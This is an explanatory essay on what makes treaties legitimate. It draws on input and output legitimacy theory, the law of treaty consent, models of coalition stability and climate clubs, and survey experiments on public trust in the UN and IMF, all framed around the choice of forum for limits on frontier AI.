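# Universal UN Forums and Like-Minded Coalitions: What Makes a Treaty Legitimate, and What That Means for Limits on Frontier AI

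## Why states and publics accept a treaty: process and results

Governments make treaties, which are written agreements between states under international law, to deal with problems that none of them can solve alone, such as ozone depletion and the spread of nuclear technology. No world government enforces these agreements, so a treaty works only to the extent that governments join it, pass the laws it calls for and keep to them when that becomes difficult. They are more likely to do so if they and their publics regard the treaty as legitimate, meaning that it rightfully binds them. People have long disagreed about what makes a treaty legitimate, and much of the disagreement is about who writes the text.

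Governments can negotiate a treaty in a universal forum or in a like-minded coalition. A universal forum is open to all 193 members of the United Nations on formally equal terms, so the delegate from Fiji has the same right as the delegate from China to propose wording and to object. In a like-minded coalition, a smaller group of governments that already want similar rules, say twenty, agree on a text and then invite the rest to sign it. The universal negotiation will usually take longer, and the wording may weaken as delegates look for something everyone can accept. The twenty states can move faster and ask more of each other, but the other 173 will have had no part in the text, and any of them can give that as a reason for refusing it.

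Governments that want a binding limit on frontier AI must also choose between a universal UN forum and a like-minded coalition. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, which a few companies build. A binding limit would be a treaty duty not to train, deploy or permit systems beyond a stated threshold unless they meet set conditions. The theory relevant to this choice predates frontier AI, and most of it began as theory about democracy.

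### Two grounds for obeying

The usual vocabulary comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), Scharpf argues that a legitimating argument must establish that people have a moral duty to obey a collective decision even when it goes against their own preferences. He finds two such arguments in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. The first is that government "by the people" deserves obedience because its rules come from the people's own expressed wishes. The second is that government "for the people" deserves obedience because its rules solve problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

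For treaties, input legitimacy is acceptance based on how states made a rule, meaning who took part, on what terms and with what vote. Output legitimacy is acceptance based on what a rule achieves for those it affects. The 193-state text has an obvious advantage in input legitimacy, while the twenty-state text may have an advantage in output legitimacy if its stricter rules work.

The two grounds conflict most sharply over how to make decisions. Consensus does best on input, since someone who has agreed to a rule can hardly complain about it afterwards. But Scharpf points out that it can do badly on output, because when preferences diverge, the search for agreement may block every effective solution. Majority rule gets more done, but the losers have to obey, which is fair only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare. Scharpf thinks this presupposes a shared identity, which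 193 states seem unlikely to have.

Scharpf also describes a problem in European economic policy that closely fits coalitions. German institutions could make the interest-rate policy of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, legitimate in Germany, but the same policy could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised it. Similarly, if twenty states form a coalition, fair debate and free votes among them do not give a twenty-first state a reason to obey.

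Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third term, "throughput" legitimacy, which refers to how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the procedure is between input and output.

Robert Keohane, an American scholar of international relations, applied Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy to international bodies and drew a stronger conclusion than the distinction requires. *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism* (Keohane, 2006) argues that the United Nations and related bodies are not notably efficient. They depend on states for money and troops, so they respond slowly and often partially, and they cannot win compliance on their record. They get results only after governments find the process acceptable, so for such bodies "output legitimacy depends on input legitimacy". The case for the process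 is that it includes more interests, so delegates raise more objections, which may improve the deliberation and should make the decision easier to accept.

That argument holds for slow universal organisations, but less clearly for twenty capable states with a narrow task, which might earn acceptance through results. Keohane's own history partly supports this possibility, since he notes that powerful states acting alone have often started effective multilateralism. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development grew out of the Marshall Plan, an American initiative. However, Keohane's argument applies fully where a coalition's results depend on outsiders changing their behaviour.

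Formal equality can also leave weak states with little influence. They can outvote strong states in most UN forums, but they may lack the staff to analyse a complex issue. Keohane adds that they may not dare to defy a powerful neighbour, creditor or trading partner. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) repeats a Secretary-General's admission that many countries cannot take full part in the treaty system because they lack expertise and resources.

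Helping small states take part can make an organisation less effective. *Small States and the 'Throughput' Legitimacy of International Organisations*, which draws on more than 300 interviews with officials and politicians, describes a cycle in which organisations bring in more states to answer criticism of unequal participation, find decisions harder to reach, and then lose credit for being ineffective. Francis Gurry, then head of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), accepted in 2013 that the process of universal negotiation is burdensome, but defended it because "arguably the weakest are most protected in the multilateral world".

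The political scientist Jens Steffek distinguishes output legitimacy from effectiveness in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest* (2015). He argues that an institution has output legitimacy when its results serve the public interest, which for a global institution means the interest of the global public. To meet this standard, an institution must be able to keep powerful factions in check and protect human rights, and it must base its decisions on sound knowledge. A coalition therefore does not earn output legitimacy just by reaching its own goals quickly and cheaply, because those goals may be those of a faction.

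Steffek's argument also counts against universal forums. To serve the public interest, institutions may need some shielding from the input side, where powerful factions press their claims. The danger is that experts then act on the interests they assume people have without hearing the ones people express, which Steffek calls technocratic paternalism.

### The right to rule, and the belief in it

"Legitimate" has two meanings, and people arguing about treaties switch between them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes the two. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which covers both making rules and imposing consequences for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, but whether the institution has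 the right is a moral judgement that needs an argument.

People may misjudge whether a treaty or institution is morally legitimate. A public may trust a body that serves a few rich members, and a government may denounce a fair treaty because it dislikes what the treaty requires of it. Belief in a treaty's legitimacy affects its prospects more directly than moral legitimacy does, since governments and voters act on what they believe. But people who call a treaty illegitimate usually mean that it is morally unjustified, and a poll showing that most respondents disagree does not answer that objection.

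Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane first reject three simple standards of legitimacy. One is state consent, which holds that an institution is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal steps. They reply that many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring every state's consent would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. They doubt the usual defence of that veto, that it protects weak states from strong ones, because weak states are the majority inside multilateral institutions and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside them.

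They then consider counting only the consent of democracies. They keep this as a presumptive requirement but find it insufficient. For a weak democracy, staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would be so costly that joining is "hardly voluntary". Democratic governments also answer to their own voters and not to the foreigners their decisions affect. Since democracies tend to be richer, a rule that rests on their consent alone may work against the world's poorest people. This is a serious problem for any coalition of wealthy democracies that offers its shared values as its credentials. The last candidate, democracy on a world scale, fails for lack of a world public and of institutions to serve it. (One vote per state, as in the UN, is a different thing from one vote per person.)

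In place of these, Buchanan and Keohane propose three standards of their own.

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustice, which they understand mainly as violating the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. It need not promote those rights actively, unless someone can show that it has a duty to.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must deliver benefits that states could not get otherwise. If a feasible alternative would do significantly better, meets the moral minimum and would not cost too much to switch to, the institution's claim weakens.
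- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must roughly match its declared procedures and goals. Their example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks while UN bodies neglected their own rules on accountability. A WTO that promised the gains of trade to all and consistently shut out its weaker members would fail in the same way.

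These criteria are presumptive, so an institution that falls short on one might still deserve support if the alternative were bad enough. The more criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

None of the three criteria depends on how many states negotiated the treaty. A twenty-state treaty could meet all of them, and a universal one that achieved nothing would have difficulty meeting the second. Buchanan and Keohane concede, though, that a ban on violating basic rights does not answer the familiar complaint that rich countries dominate these bodies and take an unjustifiably large share of the gains. People disagree about what fairness requires here, and rather than try to settle it, Buchanan and Keohane ask that the institution stay open to challenge. It must publish usable information, justify its more controversial policies in public,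 and let outsiders contest even the question of whom it should answer to. They observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. On this view, a coalition could partly make up for non-members' lack of input by giving them a real means of contesting its rules, short of a vote.

### What consent does in law

State consent may be a poor moral test, but it determines which states a treaty legally binds. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains that the Convention largely wrote down customary law that already bound states, so its rules apply well beyond the states that have joined it. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties. Under Article 34, it creates neither obligations nor rights for any other state without that state's consent.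 A treaty rule can also bind outsiders if it becomes customary law. A coalition of twenty states therefore cannot bind the other 173 by treaty alone, and the same is true of a UN conference and the states it outvotes.

A state consents to a treaty in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its form and content, and states then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to the treaty's terms. Signing does create a good-faith obligation not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state commits itself internationally when it later ratifies the treaty, often after its parliament has approved. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede instead. The World Intellectual Property Organization defines accession as accepting the offer to join a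 treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty binds no state until it meets the conditions its text sets for entry into force. If the text sets none, Article 24 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires every negotiating state to consent, so one holdout among 193 could keep the treaty from ever taking effect. Drafters nearly always specify a number of ratifications instead. The Convention itself needed 35, and it entered into force in January 1980 after states adopted it in May 1969. It has 45 signatories and, as of February 2026, 118 parties, so at least 73 joined without having signed.

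The number of ratifications alone can mislead, because some treaties cannot achieve their purpose without certain states, known as essential parties. If a ban on a chemical needed thirty-five ratifications, thirty-five countries that had never made the chemical could bring the ban into force without changing production.

Adopting a treaty's text and joining the treaty are separate decisions, and the voting rule governs only the first. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all states taking part in the drafting must agree to the text by default. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences prefer consensus, under which a proposal passes if no participating state formally objects. If all 193 UN member states voted, 129 could adopt a text that the other 64 opposed,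 but under consensus a single objecting state could block it.

Majority voting between states is thus milder than the majority voting within states that Scharpf describes. The 64 outvoted states need not obey the treaty, because they can decline to ratify it. Outvoting them is therefore much less unjust, but also much less useful if they include parties essential to the treaty. Consensus avoids outvoting essential parties by making negotiators deal with each objection before they adopt the text, though they may have to make concessions to do so. It still doesn't guarantee ratification, since a parliament may reject a treaty that its country's delegation did not oppose.

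The separation between drafting a treaty and joining it matters more for a coalition. The Vienna Convention distinguishes a "negotiating State", which took part in drawing up and adopting the text, from a "party", which has consented to the treaty and for which it is in force. Wide membership doesn't prove wide participation in the drafting, since a treaty negotiated by twenty states can end up with 150 parties, at least 130 of which accepted wording they didn't negotiate. The founders also control who can join later, because a state may accede only if the treaty or its negotiators provided for that, or if all the parties later agree. A state that joins later can try to opt out of particular clauses by entering a reservation, but the founders may have prohibited reservations.

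The consent rule also does not protect outsiders from a treaty's effects. If the twenty agree to buy certain goods only from producers who follow their rules, a non-party has no obligations under the treaty, but its exporters must comply or lose the sale. These are club-made rules, meaning rules that a limited group writes and that bind, pressure or affect states outside the group. A poor country that depends on those buyers may well accede eventually, and its accession will be legally valid. Buchanan and Keohane cite the trade rules of the Uruguay Round, the 1986–94 negotiations that created the WTO, as a case where poor countries' consent was "merely nominal" because their alternatives were so unattractive.

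## Wide membership or demanding rules: the theory and the treaty data

Most governments that propose a treaty want it to have both breadth and depth. Breadth is how many states join, and which ones. Depth is how much the treaty changes what they would otherwise have done. The two can conflict because the simplest way to win over a reluctant state is to ask less of it, and when decisions require consensus, the most reluctant state can keep the requirements low for everyone.

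A good compliance record can make a treaty look more demanding than it is. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing against scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states keep most of their treaty commitments even though other states rarely punish violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording or a lack of capacity, and so thought that advice and aid work better than threats.

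Downs and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts, hears few wrong notes, and decides the orchestras never needed the rehearsals they lost. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

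Their model shows why treaties without enforcement tend to be shallow. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so it takes a longer punishment to deter cheating. A 5 percent cut holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. At the discount rate they use, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

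Arms control fits this pattern. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides already planned, so it was easy to comply with. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000.

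The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they were deep but had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate over how to count them, because the Soviet system was collapsing and nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have built without them. Any measurement of depth has the same problem, since it requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty.

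### Starting small

The same three authors offered advice for founders in 1998. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, quotes their claim that "large multilaterals that start out small will tend to become deeper" than those that start with many members. He illustrates the reasoning with eleven states ranked from most to least keen to reduce pollution. Members vote on a single pollution level for all of them, and the member in the middle decides the vote. That is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five keenest join, which makes the rule much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as each becomes willing to accept strict rules.

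The European Community began in a similar way, with six founding states, partly because other Western European governments did not want to integrate as far. The disadvantage is that the states left out go on as before. Whether a small start is worth it depends on how much the stricter rule gains compared with how much is lost by leaving those states out.

Suppose five states each emit 100 units of a pollutant, and the largest cuts they would accept are 50, 40, 30, 10 and 5 percent. A consensus treaty can require cuts of only 5 percent, which removes 25 units in total. A coalition treaty that requires 30 percent loses the last two states, but the other three remove a total of 90 units.

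Leakage may erase some of that gain. It occurs when the restricted activity moves to states outside the coalition or grows there. If a factory closes in a member state and an outsider's factory takes over its orders, the coalition has met its target with little benefit to anyone. In the 90-unit example, the coalition stays ahead of the consensus text until leakage exceeds about 72 percent, when only 25 units are left.

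Suppose now that the two reluctant states emit 200 units each and the other three share the remaining 100. The consensus text still removes 25 units (5 percent of 500), but the 30 percent treaty removes only 30. Leakage of about 17 percent would erase its 5-unit lead, and leakage may well be higher than before because the outsiders now account for four fifths of the activity. A 10 percent treaty with four members would also remove 30 units and leave only one large emitter outside.

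The number of members and the percentages they will accept are the same in both cases, but the coalition loses most of its advantage because the states that matter most are no longer in it. Who joins therefore matters more than how many join. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reaches a similar conclusion about the climate. Splitting the UN negotiations into smaller groups, such as the European Union and a group of five other large economies, would not help, but negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would. Emissions would fall even if those talks broke down into two or three rival treaties. However, states outside such a group would have no say in how fast emissions fell, even if they suffered most of the damage.

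### Different duties for different states

The argument so far assumes that a treaty requires the same percentage cut from all its parties. Gilligan argues that this assumption produces the tradeoff between wide membership and demanding rules. Suppose two states care about a shared sea and a third does not. The third wants to keep its own pollution high but would rather the others kept theirs low, so the other two have no reason to pollute more if it joins. The treaty can therefore set strict limits for the first two states and a loose one for the third, and all three gain.

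In the five-state example, a treaty with differentiated obligations sets each state's cut at the largest it will accept. When the states emit equal amounts, this treaty removes 135 units, compared with 90 for the coalition. When the reluctant states are the large emitters, it removes 70 units, compared with 30 for the coalition. In both cases it removes more than either of the other treaties, even though the most reluctant state never cuts more than 5 percent.

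In Gilligan's own model, a broader treaty can also make the keener states do more. One state proposes a treaty that offers each of the others just enough to make accepting as good as continuing to bargain. In his numerical case, four states would emit 1 unit each if left alone and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the world total to about 3.47. When the fifth joins, the total falls to about 2.18. The fifth state's emissions fall from 2 to only 1.34, while the combined emissions of the original four fall from about 1.47 to 0.84. The four accept deeper cuts because the largest polluter now makes cuts in return.

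A single standard is sometimes unavoidable. Countries that share a currency cannot each have their own money supply, and members of a customs union need one external tariff. Gilligan expects the tradeoff to return in such cases. Pollution limits can differ between countries, as they did under the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

His model also assumes that states care how much others pollute but don't compare burdens, although such comparisons matter in real negotiations. A government may refuse to cut pollution by 50 percent while a trade competitor cuts 5 percent, either because its industry would lose business or because its voters would find the deal unfair. The largest cut a state will accept may then depend on what others do, so light duties for some could reduce what the rest will accept.

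The model also rules out free riding by assuming that if any invited state refuses the treaty, no treaty takes effect and bargaining continues. In the numerical case, the fifth state would be better off outside a four-state treaty than inside a five-state one. It joins only because refusing would leave it with no treaty. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state. His reply to Downs and colleagues therefore counters the claim that reluctant members must weaken everyone's duties, but it does not explain why a state would join when it can enjoy the benefits from outside.

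### Why states stay out

The economist Scott Barrett made that question central to the study of environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) studies treaties that their parties keep because doing so is in their own interest. In the first of its two models, countries also decide whether to sign. A coalition is usually considered stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

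*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives a simple version of the resulting theory. Each country pays for its own cuts and benefits from everyone else's. An extra cut of *x* costs a country *bx*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Every unit that another country cuts is worth *c* to it. Members choose the cuts that are best for the coalition as a whole. In a coalition of *m* members, each makes an extra cut of (*m* − 1)*c*/*b*, because it takes account of the benefit to its *m* − 1 partners.

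If one member leaves, it makes no extra cuts, and the remaining members each cut slightly less because they have one fewer partner. Staying is worth (*m* − 1)²/2 to a member and leaving is worth (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2), in units of *c*²/*b*.

| Members in the coalition | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

A coalition of three is barely stable. In any larger coalition, each member would do better to leave while the others continued to cooperate. The values of *b* and *c* don't affect this, because they change the payoffs from staying and leaving in the same proportion. A more harmful pollutant therefore does not produce a larger coalition. With ten countries, full cooperation would give each country 40.5, while the stable treaty of three gives its members 2 each and the seven outsiders 6 each.

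Barrett (1999) found that the limit on how many countries can sustain full cooperation varies by problem, from fewer than three to at least 200. In a numerical example published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), up to 67 countries can sustain it, provided that they hardly discount the future. But Barrett also found that cooperation among all the world's 200 or so countries can hold only when the gains from it are small.

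Countries that cooperate repeatedly can deter cheating by threatening to suspend their own cuts for a time. But carrying out the threat also hurts the countries that make it, and it hurts them more when cooperation is worth more. If they would rather forgive the cheater and resume the treaty, the threat is not credible. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain where it would do the most good.

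Many real treaties have far more than three parties, which Harstad says researchers call the "Paradox of International Agreements". This may be partly because the model makes leaving too easy, with the remaining members carrying on with slightly smaller cuts. They might instead respond with a short-term agreement that they can renegotiate once the country that left returns. Harstad shows that this response can hold a larger coalition together when clean technology matters. Countries invest less in that technology if they expect to renegotiate soon, because a country that has already lowered the cost of its cuts will have to accept a tighter limit. The lost investment also hurts any country that leaves, which gives members more reason to stay.

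Shallow duties are another explanation, and Harstad argues that they may be worth accepting. If members give each other's welfare as much weight as their own when they decide how much to cut, the largest stable coalition has three members. If they give it half as much weight, the largest has five, and with a tenth as much it has 21. Each member of the 21-country treaty cuts as much as each member of the three-country one, because it gives a tenth of the weight to ten times as many partners. The total cut is therefore seven times as large.

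This works only while lower demands keep attracting new members. If few relevant countries remain outside, or if the ones inside would have joined anyway, the weaker text gives up cuts and gains nothing in return. Other theoretical work also finds cases where breadth is better. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, relaxed the usual assumption about rationality and found that countries often do better with a treaty that takes effect only if everyone joins. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep, long-lived ones.

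### Charging outsiders

A coalition can attract members by penalizing countries that stay out, instead of by asking less of those that join. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club adopt a common target price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff applies to the value of the goods, whatever their carbon content, so its main purpose is to persuade other countries to join. Nordhaus found that without penalties, the only stable coalitions were ones that cut emissions very little. With small trade penalties, a large coalition became stable.

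The size of a climate club depends on what it requires of its members. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), a report on one of his lectures, says that a majority of world regions would join at a carbon price of $25 or $50 a ton, but that participation was lower at higher prices. Peterson's *Climate Club*, a proposal that draws on Nordhaus's modelling, puts the tariff needed for high participation at 4 percent for carbon prices of up to $50.

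An invented example shows why the carbon price matters. A country sells $60 billion of goods a year to club members, so a 4 percent tariff could cost it up to $2.4 billion. At a carbon price of $50 a ton, it would cut 40 million tons at an average cost of $25, or $1 billion in total, so joining is cheaper than paying the tariff. If the price doubles to $100, it might cut twice as much at twice the average cost. Joining would then cost $4 billion, and the country would rather pay the tariff. The club could raise the tariff, but outsiders might retaliate. The tariff also has little effect unless the club includes important export markets, so the choice of founding members matters as much as the rules.

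Nordhaus's club therefore offers a way to combine wide membership with demanding rules, but a state that joins only to protect its exports may be consenting in name only, as poor countries did in the Uruguay Round. The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by restricting trade with non-parties, but its restrictions were aimed at particular chemicals and products that contained them. A tariff on everything a country exports puts much more pressure on it to join.

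### What the treaty data show

The theories disagree about how common the tradeoff is, and researchers have tried to settle this by counting ratifications. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examine whether demanding treaties generally attract fewer states. They start with a case used by Downs and colleagues, in which governments reached consensus on a Mediterranean protection plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

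Their sample is 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They break depth into several features, recording whether each treaty has specific numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, a way to settle disputes, aid for its parties, and a secretariat. They relate these features to the number of ratifications each treaty had by 2006, allowing for its subject and how long it had been open.

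Numerical targets did reduce participation. Treaties with them received about 30 percent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties. Monitoring and enforcement made no statistically significant difference. Treaties with a dispute settlement procedure had 29 percent more ratifications, and those that offered aid to all parties had 79 percent more. Treaties that offered aid to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many, the largest difference. The Montreal Protocol, which combined targets, monitoring and enforcement with such aid, had 164 ratifications.

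Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more states to join. The finding on aid supports this and fits Gilligan's argument, because aid lets the same treaty cost different states different amounts. But the figure for developing countries is too large to attribute to aid alone. Treaties that need developing countries are more likely to offer them aid, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully correct for this kind of problem.

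The finding on enforcement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers coded nearly every feature as present or absent, so a token inspection clause counts the same as a strict one. They accept that most of the monitoring and enforcement provisions in their sample may be little more than nominal, in which case governments had no reason to fear them. A numerical target also doesn't show how far a treaty made states change course, which is what Downs and colleagues mean by depth. Even a precise target can match what governments had already planned, as the SALT II limits did.

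Their data also begin only once a treaty exists. If negotiators weaken a text until most governments can accept it, that tradeoff happens before ratification and the data miss it. For this reason, Bernauer and colleagues say they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states. They add that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty at all. Their results are more useful to a government designing a treaty that negotiators are ready to conclude than to one deciding whether to negotiate in a universal forum.

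*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later working paper from 2021, avoids some of these difficulties by following the same institutions as they grew. It examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 states founded in 1947, and its successor, the WTO. Both usually decide by consensus, so each new member is another state that can object. The paper measures depth by how much membership increased trade, which is closer to Downs and colleagues' definition. The published version found that both institutions had the largest effect on trade when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more states joined and eventually became statistically insignificant.

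This is the clearest evidence for the tradeoff, though it comes from only two closely related institutions. It does not show that starting small fails, because the GATT never followed the advice to admit states only as they became ready for strict rules. Gilligan notes that the GATT's founders invited a wide range of states, protectionist or not, and gave former colonies easy entry. The average effect could also have fallen because later members took on lighter duties or had less trade to gain, even if the rules still worked for the founders.

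In the European Union, by contrast, cooperation deepened as membership grew. Gilligan suggests that members managed this partly by giving up on identical rules in some areas. Instead of agreeing on one standard for a product, they agreed to accept goods that met each other's standards.

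## What surveys and experiments find about trust in international bodies

Ratification records show only what governments did with a treaty. Political scientists have mostly used survey experiments to study what the public thinks of a treaty, and whether people care more about how states made the rules or about what the rules achieved. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of an international organisation, ask how much confidence they have in it, and compare the average answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck was probably caused by the descriptions.

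### Praise for the UN and the IMF

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports such an experiment, run online in late 2016 with national samples of 1,586 Germans, 1,393 Americans, 1,384 South Africans and 1,358 Filipinos. Most respondents read one sentence praising an organisation before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group gave ratings without reading a sentence. One sentence said that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and another that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) responds on time to financial crises. The researchers invented the statements and made them all positive. People tend to react more strongly to criticism than to praise, so using only praise made an effect harder to find.

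Three of the statements were about procedure, which bears on input legitimacy, and three were about performance, which bears on output legitimacy. When the researchers combined the ratings for all the organisations, every statement raised confidence by a statistically significant amount.

| What respondents read about | Type | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
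| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Performance | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

The average rise was 0.38 points for procedure and 0.43 for performance, so neither clearly mattered more. All the effects are small for an 11-point scale, though the largest is about the size of the gap between the Security Council and the IMF in the control group. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that continuous exposure would have a larger effect than a single sentence. That seems plausible, but outside a survey people also hear from an organisation's critics. Most people know little about how these bodies work, so criticism could probably shift their views at least as easily as praise.

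An equal say, the main thing a universal forum offers, had the smallest effect. Efficient decision-making, which a coalition can more easily promise, had nearly twice the effect. But Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that the public sees organisations as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. People may react more strongly to privilege than to equality, which would fit their stronger reaction to bad news. Governments also object to unequal treatment. Many African governments distrust the International Criminal Court because they think it holds African leaders to a different standard.

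Nearly half the respondents lived in the Philippines or South Africa, but these respondents had internet access and could answer a questionnaire in English. At the time, only a little over 40 percent of Filipinos and a little over half of South Africans were online. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) later extended the analysis to four regional bodies, including the African Union. It found that a wider range of qualities mattered to people in the Philippines and the United States than in Germany and South Africa, so the difference did not follow national wealth.

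### Why nothing changed opinion on climate

The effects differed by organisation. All six statements except the one about an equal say raised confidence in the IMF. Only the two about democracy raised confidence in the UN's work on security. None had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change, which represents the UN climate convention in this experiment.

Dellmuth and colleagues offer possible reasons. People may approve of fighting climate change so strongly that they care little how the UN does it, whereas the IMF's goals are more controversial. The climate convention also has little power over states, so people may demand less of it. Critics have attacked economic organisations on many grounds, which may have taught the public to judge them on many grounds. Respondents may also have known more about UN climate work and held firmer views of it, especially as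 the survey took place less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement.

*Communication about Authority and Purpose* (2023) reports a later experiment that can be used to check the idea about purpose. Dellmuth and Tallberg used a conjoint design, in which people compare pairs of invented organisations whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately. In May 2019, they showed four pairs to each of 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans, who rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9 and chose one from each pair.

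In the United States, giving an organisation the purpose of fighting climate change rather than ensuring peace and security lowered confidence in it by 0.309 points, more than any other purpose did. This suggests that not everyone approves of that purpose. In Germany it made no significant difference. The conference version of the study, Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy* (2022), breaks the US result down by party. Republicans chose an organisation with a climate mission 33 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for one that ensured peace and security. Democrats chose the climate organisation about 53 percent of the time.

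So an organisation with a climate mission can still be controversial, at least in the United States. These results fit better with Dellmuth's (2019) separate comment on the first experiment, that people probably judge climate institutions by their existing beliefs and by wider cultural conflicts. If so, redesigning the institutions would do little to change how people see them.

The explanation about power is harder to test. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi came closest in an experiment reported in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding…* (2017) and published in a journal in 2019. They described a "Global Climate Conference" to about 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States, and gave it more power in some versions than in others. The extra power did not change how legitimate people found the conference on average, or what they thought of its procedures and performance. But Anderson and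 colleagues did not combine more power with better or worse procedures, so they could not show whether people judge a powerful climate body more strictly.

However, respondents who thought well of the conference's procedures and performance were more likely to consider it legitimate. This suggests that procedures and performance may matter for climate bodies after all, but it could also mean that people who like the conference rate everything about it highly.

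Timing could still explain the weaker result for climate bodies, because the fieldwork for both experiments on climate institutions took place in 2016, soon after the Paris negotiations. Sample size could also explain it. In the 2016 experiment with the six statements, only about 820 people read each statement about each organisation. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two groups of 820 would have to differ by about 0.24 points for the difference to be significant, and the experiment would miss an effect the size of the one for an equal say about half the time. A significant result for the IMF and an insignificant one for climate also don't prove that the two effects differ. The experiment gives good reason to think that praise has a smaller effect on ratings of climate bodies, but not that it has no effect.

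### Majority votes and powerful states

The climate conference experiment also bears on how a universal forum should make decisions. Anderson and colleagues told respondents that 190 countries would decide how much to cut emissions, either by consensus or by majority vote. Each country would then carry out the decision either automatically or only after its legislature approved it. Respondents said whether they agreed that the conference served an important role in society and that it should continue to make decisions.

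Moving from consensus and legislative approval to majority voting and automatic implementation made no significant difference in either country. This result is weak grounds for a government to outvote objectors, because the estimates are imprecise. For the statement about the conference's role, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in agreement spanned 18 percentage points in each country, so the experiment could have missed a shift of several points.

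The voting rule may also have meant little to many respondents. Americans thought consensus gave their country more control than majority voting did, but Germans saw no significant difference. People in both countries recognised that automatic implementation reduced national control, but it did not lower perceived legitimacy on average. Among people with more interest in international politics, giving the conference more power raised its perceived legitimacy, perhaps because people who follow climate policy closely want a stronger body. The same people might react differently to a vote that required their own country to stop a profitable activity.

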